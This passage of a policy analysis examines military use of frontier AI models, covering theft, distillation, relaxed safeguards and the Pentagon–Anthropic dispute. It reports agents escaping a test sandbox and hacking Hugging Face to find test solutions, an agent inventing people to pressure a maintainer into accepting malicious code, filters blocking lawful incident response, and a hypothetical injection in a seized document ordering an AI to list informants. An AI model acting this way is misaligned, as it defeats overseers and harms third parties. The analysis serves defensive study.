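How much more a thief could learn depends mostly on the fine-tuning data. Weights fine-tuned on manuals and invented examples would contain no secrets, but if the developer used real intelligence reports, a patient thief might recover names or passages from them.

Stolen weights would not show what military users had typed, which documents they had given the model, or what they did with its answers, unless the developer had trained the stolen version on records of their earlier conversations.

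A thief inside the company might not need the weights. The fine-tuning examples, the test questions and engineers' emails about the model's mistakes would be easier to understand and are small enough to copy in seconds.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. The rival sends the model many problems, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distilling Claude through networks of false accounts, used because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

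Anthropic says it has caught seven Chinese AI developers doing this since its first disclosure in February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, the largest such campaign it has measured, and over 23 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign involved nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

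An earlier set of campaigns involved about 16 million exchanges, which the researcher Nathan Lambert put at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long on average, they would total between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. Even if Alibaba discarded most of its tokens, it may still have had far more than that.

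Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked the US government for help against them, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. However, Google and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns.

The benefit of distillation is harder to measure. CNAS points out that a proper measurement would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that sell. CNAS argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if all this effort weren't helping. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

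The most useful thing to copy is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers, so companies encrypt or hide it. In August, Transformer reported on a paper describing a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that could expose the full traces. The companies had known about it since May and, according to Transformer, had done nothing. Leaving a known flaw open for about three months is a worse sign in a military supplier than the flaw itself, and it counts equally against all three.

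The paper reports "suggestive but inconclusive" evidence that Chinese companies used such traces to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Anthropic has since described Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) collecting Claude's traces, so the evidence that they collected traces is now stronger than the evidence that the traces improved their models. Anthropic has also added protections for the traces, some of them with its Fable 5.1 model.

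Distillation has limits that stealing the weights doesn't. The copier can use only models that the company offers to customers, and safeguards can interfere. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but switched to an older Claude and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

But a company could reach the top of RAND's security scale and still have its model's abilities copied through its public service, possibly without noticing. CNAS notes that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon promises not to share their questions or the answers with Anthropic. The copied model also lacks the original's safeguards, and Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects.

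These campaigns also exposed military data to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese armed forces, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests included working passwords for a government database. Both thought they were dealing only with a Chinese company.

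### What a military contract adds

Most of the harm described in this section would exist even if AI companies had no military customers. OpenAI would still keep Astra and its successors on its own servers, and Chinese companies would still try to distil them. Hackers with a stolen Astra could attack the Pentagon and its contractors whether or not the Pentagon had ever bought anything from OpenAI.

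Military contracts also contribute little money toward building stronger models. Transformer reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year. Its 2025 Pentagon contract is capped at $200 million, which would be 0.5% of that revenue even if the department spent it all in one year.

A military contract adds some harm. It gives an enemy a reason to search a stolen public model for weaknesses that the military's copy shares. It may also create a customised version and training material that would not otherwise exist to be stolen. It gives spies one more reason to target the company, although they already have many.

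How much harm a military contract adds therefore depends on the kind of contract. Putting a standard model on an office network adds very little beyond the shared weaknesses. Training a special version on real military data and keeping it on the company's own servers adds the most. If the training happens in a government data centre and the company keeps no copy, someone who breaks into the company can't take that version, though they could still take the public model it came from.

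## What changes when a military model has weaker safeguards

A military model with weaker safeguards can cause trouble even if no one steals it. Someone may log in with a soldier's password, or the model may read a document with malicious instructions during ordinary work. The effect depends on which safeguards the supplier weakened, and people use "relaxing" to mean four different changes.

### Four ways to relax a model

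| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the usage policy | A written ban on some use | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring | Amend the contract |
| Fine-tuning to refuse less | Some of the refusals stored in the weights | Filters and monitoring, if someone runs them | Install a different model |
| Switching off filters | Software that blocks requests or answers as they pass | Trained refusals | Switch the filters back on |
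| Less monitoring by the company | The company's view of what users do, and its chance to step in | Whatever the customer logs for itself | Get the customer's consent |

An exception to the usage policy does not change the software. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may adapt its rules for selected government bodies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its independent oversight and its willingness to keep talking with the company. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply.

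That page, dated March 16, 2026, is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Claude Gov's policy already allowed offensive cyber operations in January. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't count lawful military hacking as "malicious", or perhaps Claude Gov's own policy replaces the public one. The page also limits exceptions to models at ASL-2, one level below the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic described in August. Finding out what the Pentagon could do with Claude would require reading the contract.

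An exception in a contract can also have no effect on its own, because a model trained to decline a request will still decline it. According to Fortune (2026), the two limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were both in the contract and in safeguards built into the models. Deleting the contract terms would have left those safeguards in place.

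Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as its other models. The change seems reasonable, since nearly every document an intelligence analyst handles carries a secrecy marking, but narrow training can have wider effects. For example, fine-tuning models on novels made them recite books by other authors. The usual safety tests would show whether Claude Gov had become more willing to help a member of the public make a weapon, but they would be less likely to show how it behaves when an analyst asks for something they aren't supposed to have.

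Filters are easier to remove and restore. On Anthropic's generally available models, they block prohibited hacking work such as writing malware. Outside testers and some early customers get versions with these filters reduced, and Anthropic says partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, one of its restricted models, use it without the hacking safeguards. So a military customer that wants the filters removed is asking for something approved civilian customers already have.

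Sources disagree about how Claude Gov is monitored. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) reports that its filters could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic engineers working with the military could monitor queries. The court later treated it as undisputed that the monitoring software cannot intervene and that Anthropic cannot see the prompts. The court record deserves more weight, because the blog post dates from the first days of the dispute and relies partly on private sources. In both accounts, Claude Gov kept its trained refusals.

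OpenAI contrasts itself with other labs, which it says reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It says it gives the Pentagon no "guardrails off" models. The criticism is about half right for Claude Gov, whose monitoring and usage policy are weaker but whose refusals remain.

OpenAI also weakened a safeguard, on a different platform. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" for the ChatGPT service on GenAI.mil, which meant that OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions, whether for moral or technical reasons. Because each company has weakened a different safeguard, a buyer who asks only whether a model is "relaxed" will learn very little.

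### The clause about refusal rates

The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in an updated OpenAI contract, P00003. Biddle also obtained a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicating that they agreed to an expanded version of P00003 that day.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text looked like an earlier draft by the department. By his account, OpenAI rejected the language and the department removed it, so it isn't in the signed contract. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman was vaguer in an interview, suggesting "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the signed contract.

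The Intercept has decent grounds for doubt. It asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. The government has blacked out the same section of the February 27 contract, so outsiders can't check whether the clause remained in it.

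OpenAI's denial could still be right. A draft and a final text might carry the same number, and an office that releases more than 400 pages can send the wrong file. The denial is also categorical, which would be a foolish risk if a later release could disprove it. But the Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the final section, and the lawyer's reversal makes its word alone hard to rely on. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon proposed the clause, since OpenAI says so itself.

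A contract clause that only counts refusals is badly designed. Suppose a model gets 1,000 requests in a day and refuses 30, wrongly blocking lawful work in 27 cases and stopping someone from doing something they shouldn't in the other three. Fixing the 27 mistakes would cut the refusal rate from 3% to 0.3%. The supplier could get it to zero by removing the three correct refusals as well, and the clause would reward it for doing so. The department would do better to list the tasks the model must carry out and test it on those.

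### Why the military wants fewer refusals

Soldiers can't appeal a model's refusal in the middle of an operation. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic says the question was routine, but Emil Michael took it as a sign that the Pentagon might lose access to Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one".

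The same month, according to a defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile launched at the United States. The official's summary of Amodei's answer began "You could call us". This account comes from one side of a bad-tempered meeting. If it is accurate, the answer was a poor one, because there would be no time for a phone call with a missile in the air.

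Neither story describes a refusal that cost anyone their life. The better-documented cases involve civilians. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. This meant submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

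A military cyber unit would have the same difficulty with the same filters. The refusals here did nothing for safety, because they slowed the victim of an attack and led it to switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A defence department would make roughly the same switch if its American suppliers kept blocking lawful work. Claude also blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

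Filters built for the public have to rely almost entirely on the wording of a request. An analyst who wants to know how a militia builds its roadside bombs, so that a convoy can avoid them, may type the same question as someone who wants to build one. On a classified network, the department already knows who is asking and what their job is, so a model whose safeguards didn't take this into account would be a bad military tool.

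This is an argument for relaxing safeguards for particular people doing particular jobs. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme that gives approved defenders wider access, and left everyone else's access unchanged. A defence department could likewise let a cyber unit's model help with hacking while keeping the safeguards on an Army recruiter's model.

Michael told DefenseScoop, "We want guardrails," but insisted that suppliers should not decide how the military operates. There is a good case for letting an elected government choose among lawful operations. But whether a model is reliable enough for a task is a technical question, and the developer usually knows more about it than the customer. The "all lawful uses" demand, as Albergotti describes it, covered both decisions, and it is much harder to defend when applied to reliability.

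### Stolen accounts and disloyal users

Suppose trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, and filters stop 90% of those that remain. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 10 get through with the filters and 100 without them. The real difference is probably smaller, because wording that gets past one safeguard will often get past the other.

The safeguards on public models can be bypassed too. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got usable help with planning an attack from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours each. Researchers at Cisco got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons in five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%.

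Even when safeguards fail this often, removing them takes away a warning of misuse. Someone using a stolen account who runs into 40 refusals in an evening leaves a pattern that a security team can notice and act on. With a model that hardly ever refuses, the same activity could look like ordinary work.

GenAI.mil has two million users, so if only one account in 10,000 were stolen, intruders would have 200 accounts. Most users rely on AI for routine office work and would lose nothing if their model refused to write malware. Giving everyone the same model with weaker safeguards would give intruders, through any of those 200 accounts, abilities that only a few users need.

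Classified networks have fewer users and are harder for outsiders to get into, so a disloyal insider is the bigger worry. Refusals do little against this person. An analyst with permission to read 10,000 reports can ask the model which of them mention informants, and that is a normal request from an analyst. Without AI, finding those reports would have taken weeks of reading, which might have looked odd.

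Catching such a person requires monitoring by someone who knows what each analyst is working on. The Pentagon can do that better than an AI company, so losing the company's monitoring matters much less if the department does its own. But if nobody at the Pentagon reads the risk scores that Claude Gov's software records, the department will have a record of the theft but won't be able to stop it.

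Relaxed versions also tend to reach people they weren't meant for. A setting intended for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on its feedback platforms for almost a year. Since this summer's incidents, Anthropic has been building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A defence department with both relaxed and standard versions of a model would need similar controls.

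### Hostile documents

Prompt injection doesn't require a login, because the hidden instructions reach the model while it is working for someone else.

Suppose soldiers seize a laptop from a militia's office, and an analyst asks an agent to summarise the 300 documents on it for an allied army. The agent can search the analyst's other files for background. One document is a dull supply list with an instruction near the end for any AI reading it to complete its summary by listing the known informants in the district.

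A human reader would find this ridiculous, but the model receives the analyst's request, the supply list and its own search results as one long run of text. Training has taught it to treat some parts as orders and others as material, but it can mistake material for orders. If it does, it searches the analyst's files, finds four names and puts them in an appendix. The analyst skims the 20 well-written pages and sends them to the allied army, where the militia has a contact.

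The network's isolation from the internet did not help, because the analyst carried the secret out. An ordinary model might have stopped this by detecting that the instruction didn't come from the analyst, or by refusing to list secret sources. A model fine-tuned to work readily with secret material is probably less likely to refuse.

Prompt injection works against current commercial models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to Claude and its protective filters in 2025, and that the researchers found injection attacks that got past the protections. OpenAI's agents showed a related weakness in July, when they left messages for one another during a test. One agent had stopped because it doubted it was allowed to continue, but it went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges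 that its agents are not careful enough about whom they work with, and the company is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Attackers who use prompt injection usually can't see whether it worked, so they have a harder time improving it by trial and error than someone typing attacks into a chatbot. They can partly make up for this by planting many documents. If each document had a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding and agents read 200 of them, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%.

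The better defences are outside the model. The agent summarising the laptop didn't need to search files on informants, so the analyst's software should have blocked it from doing so. Before a document goes to an ally, a second person could check it and software could search it for protected names. These precautions take time, and staff will be tempted to skip them. But they work regardless of how often the model refuses, so a department that takes them can accept a more compliant model than one that doesn't.

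### Two tests that went wrong in July 2026

Two incidents in the same month showed what capable agents may do with reduced safeguards. In both, testers wanted to measure the models' hacking ability, which required models that would not refuse to try.

OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the filters on customers' versions. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they got out through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. They then broke into Hugging Face, largely to find solutions to the test. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network.

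Containment failed here, and OpenAI also failed to respond properly to early signs. One team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what that meant. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on July 19.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately left internet access open, so the agents could get online without breaking out. In 10 of the runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

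In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour.

Mythos 5 apparently went out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about a fifth. Those nine cases were less independent than the count suggests, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The test also does not provide a basis for ranking the two models, because they had few runs and AISI did not design it for that purpose.

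### From a test to a military network

A military deployment could resemble these tests. The agents in OpenAI's test refused less and had no production filters, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of their reasoning. Claude Gov also refuses less on some subjects, and it runs where its developer can't observe it. The Pentagon may also want agents for hacking, the subject of both tests.

The tests differed from ordinary use in ways that made bad behaviour more likely. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. The agents kept going when they should have given up. In AISI's exercise, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI warns that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how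 likely they are elsewhere.

Commanders sometimes set impossible tasks. An agent told to find a missile launcher in a valley that doesn't contain one should report that it found nothing. An agent trained to keep trying might search systems it isn't authorized to access, or misidentify a barn as a launcher. A buyer can test for this with little effort by mixing some impossible tasks in with the real ones.

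In later experiments, OpenAI found that giving the model the standing instructions and surrounding software of the normal ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This suggests that much of the danger came from the bare test set-up, and that a model with fewer refusals could still be fairly safe inside a well-designed product. But military users often don't get the developer's product. Someone using a model inside Palantir's Maven relies on Palantir's instructions and software, so the hundredfold improvement may not carry over. Even if it did, a model that went wrong in one test run out of 10 might still go wrong in one real run out of 1,000, which would mean about five failures a day for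 a department that started 5,000 agents daily.

A classified network with no hidden route to the internet protects the outside world from a runaway agent better than OpenAI's test environment did, but it does not protect other computers on the same network. In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days working their way into the company's internal systems and gained full control of a group of research machines.

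According to Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents, its models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they may have explained away signs that the systems were real. Militaries could face the same problem because they frequently run exercises, often on the same software that they use for operations. An agent that mistook a live network for an exercise could do serious damage while following its instructions exactly.

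Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access"). It also wants them to check that each task can be solved, let the model try to break out of its enclosure under supervision before the real runs begin, and monitor every run live. These practices would work equally well for a defence department. The July 2026 tests are good evidence of what these models can do without safeguards, but weak evidence of how often a military version would do it. The Pentagon could get a better estimate by testing the exact version it plans to use, with its own software and instructions, on a sealed copy of the network.

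## What happens when the military depends on one company's model

A model can fail the military even if no one steals, poisons or manipulates it. If a department builds its work around one company's product, that company's outages, money problems and disputes become the department's problems. The Pentagon learned this in 2026 through a dispute over contract terms.

How much trouble a supplier can cause depends partly on whether the military runs its own copy of the model or uses a service that the supplier helps to run.

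| Trouble at the supplier | Military runs its own copy | Supplier helps run the service |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The copy keeps working | The service may stop |
| Break-in | The copy keeps working, but the next version needs extra checks | The department may have to disconnect until the intruder is out |
| Bankruptcy | The copy keeps working and gets no successor | The service ends unless someone takes it over |
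| Change of policy | New terms can wait for the next contract or version | The supplier may be able to change its filters quickly |
| Quarrel | The copy keeps working while the department looks for another | Depends on what the contract lets the supplier switch off |

Claude Gov is like the military having its own copy of the model, while OpenAI's classified service is closer to the shared arrangement. The separate copy is safer on this count, though the military still depends on the cloud firm or contractor whose computers run it.

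Bankruptcy is probably a small worry with the largest suppliers. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Bankruptcy would be a bigger worry with a start-up such as Reflection.

A big AI company hardly needs the military's business, and this matters more when the two disagree. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, puts Anthropic's revenue in May at more than $47 billion a year. Its two-year Pentagon agreement would have accounted for at most about 0.2% of that, so threatening to cancel it could put little pressure on the company.

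### How the quarrel with Anthropic unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version for GenAI.mil, and the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI. The order left the department's negotiators much less room to make an exception.

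Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. In the company's statement of February 26, Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that pick and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The objection to surveillance was about the law, which already lets the US government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A good model could combine millions of these records into a picture of any person's life. Better models would eventually weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but make the surveillance problem worse.

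Hegseth and Amodei had met on February 24. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions.

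Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. The California court later made much the same point. But a military that depends on one supplier can need that supplier and still distrust it. The threats show that the Pentagon thought it had few good options.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In an angry leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in his rival's deal as "safety theater".

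On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

### Leaving Claude

Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's secretary had also ordered a move away from Claude, and on March 5 the department gave itself 180 days, until September 1, to complete it. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. On that schedule, the department would finish about a month after its deadline.

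Replacing one model's files with another's takes minutes, but it is harder to find every place where a military system or a contractor's product uses the old model, test the new one there and get it approved. Instructions that staff have refined for one model may also work worse with another.

The war with Iran began within days of the break, and the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations there, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. If Michael really feared that Anthropic might disable the model during a battle, continuing to use it was an uncomfortable choice, but stopping would have taken a working tool away from people at war. The continued use is therefore weaker evidence that his fear was insincere than it first appears.

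Anthropic never withheld the model. Amodei had offered to keep supplying it for as long as necessary and to help move the work to another company. The Pentagon incurred the cost of migration because it decided to remove Claude. That cost would have been higher if Anthropic had withdrawn, or if Claude had stopped working on the day of the dispute.

It is harder to say how the change affected Maven's users. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either, but he is a poor judge of the move because he had ordered it and was defending it. The official who got more done with Claude at home was mainly complaining about GenAI.mil, which could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. Neither account measures the effect on Maven's users.

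Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute". The department could just as easily have chosen a model that fell behind its competitors and been stuck with it. This is a good argument, and it applies even to buyers who get on well with their supplier.

Using several suppliers can make sensitive information less secure, however. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of a serious break-in during a year, independently of the others. The chance that all three are broken into in the same year is 0.1%, so the department would almost always have an untouched model to fall back on. But the chance that at least one is broken into is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. If all three hold the same sensitive briefings, a spy is nearly three times as likely to read them. Several suppliers make sense if each gets only the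 information its own work requires.

The chances of two suppliers being compromised are not independent. Companies may run their models on the same cloud, hire the same contractors and use the same open-source code, so one attack could affect both.

### The government's continued use of Anthropic

The government kept working with Anthropic in other areas. In April the company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws. The California court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying it around then. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just labelled Anthropic a danger. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the government as a whole was handling it.

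That distinction is reasonable up to a point. If a flaw-finding model refuses a request, an engineer loses an afternoon, but if a model refuses in the middle of an air raid, people could die. The distinction works less well for the claim that Anthropic might tamper with its models, because a tampered flaw-finding model could omit an important flaw without anyone noticing.

On November 20 Michael was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities", he answered, nor for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer did not rule out other uses. Michael also said that Anthropic's terms ban battlefield management and weapons development. The company's public usage policy does ban weapons design, but the military had looser terms. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a site friendly to the administration, describes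 weapons development as a permitted use. Claude had also been running inside Maven, a targeting platform, which seems inconsistent with a ban on battlefield management.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on March 9 the company challenged each in a different court. The courts disagreed.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (appeals court in Washington) |
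|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 reform | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott struck down | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

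Judge Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government based its whole rationale on Michael's four-page memorandum, but gave up its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with an installed copy of Claude. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was "trust", and Lin concluded that the distrust came mostly from Anthropic's public criticism. Punishing a company for that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a proper hearing and that the record contained no evidence that officials had considered milder measures.

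Lin struck down the label under Section 3252 and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. That order would have applied to a company that makes boots for the Army and uses Claude to answer customers' emails. Lin did not say that the Pentagon had to buy Claude, and both sides agreed that it could choose its own supplier.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

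The two rulings are legally consistent because Congress worded the two statutes differently. Section 3252, whose wording dates from 2010, covers an adversary who may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 act covers any person who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its function. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the majority did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, but held that the 2018 act does not.

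The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin saw retaliation, while Katsas saw a failed contract negotiation. The ultimatum of February 24 supports Katsas's view, since Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. The ban on all business with Anthropic supports Lin's, because the Pentagon could have replaced a supplier over one clause without such a ban. Perhaps the Pentagon removed Claude because of the contract dispute but punished Anthropic so severely out of anger.

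In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that lawyers will have to settle case by case whether a contractor may use Claude for its own payroll.

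### What counted as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on three main facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped the model from doing things that government users asked for, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president.

PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports, citing the court record, that the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. They show that a supplier's restrictions can interfere with military work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to handle such work.

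The courts described the Venezuela episode differently. Katsas wrote of a dispute that left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed". In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive said something to a software vendor, but the record does not show what the worry was. Lin also wrote that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Lin's account is more detailed, but Katsas only had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and a reasonable concern can turn out to be mistaken.

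The majority's most far-reaching conclusion concerned the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so in Katsas's reading the company manipulates how Claude works, and this is a "certainty", not just a risk. He wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic did so with "noble intentions", but held that intentions don't matter under the 2018 act.

Read literally, this would cover every company that sells the Pentagon a model, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models, and those models also refuse some requests. Anthropic got the label because it would not sign the clause. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay, is now a supply chain risk. The majority would probably answer that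 the Pentagon must still show the exclusion is necessary for national security, but it readily accepted that the Pentagon had done so here.

Break-ins and leaks played almost no part in the designation. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not call Claude insecure or open to compromise. The "backdoors" in Michael's memorandum were ones Anthropic itself might use. The designation came a month before outsiders got into Mythos Preview and five months before Anthropic published its account of the year's lapses.

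The 2018 act could cover a supplier with weak security, because its phrase "any person" includes a foreign spy who alters a model on the company's computers or extracts data from it. The December ratings would support that argument about equally against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon's first big use of the law against an AI company was over a contract clause, and the Pentagon did not mention the security weakness that a hostile state could exploit.

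### Control through training and updates

After the government dropped its claim about installed copies, the case that Anthropic could interfere rested on what the company does before a copy is installed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it.

The Pentagon tests and approves each replacement for an installed Claude, so the model does not change overnight the way a phone's software does when the phone company "pushes" an update. If the testers dislike the new model, they can keep the one they have.

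Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the appeal hearing in May that if the remaining fear was that a future Claude might contain undetectable restrictions, the milder remedy was for the Pentagon to stop taking new versions, Courthouse News reports. Justice Department lawyers argued in the California case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that testing can't settle such doubts, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They have a point, since testers often miss well-hidden backdoors, but the same doubt applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

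The department could refuse new versions of Claude, but that wouldn't work for long. Free models would probably overtake the frozen version in general ability within months, and its users would be stuck with every flaw that researchers found after delivery. The supplier therefore has influence over a customer that wants to stay up to date, but that influence takes months to work. The department could look for another model in that time, and the supplier could not use its influence to stop a strike already under way.

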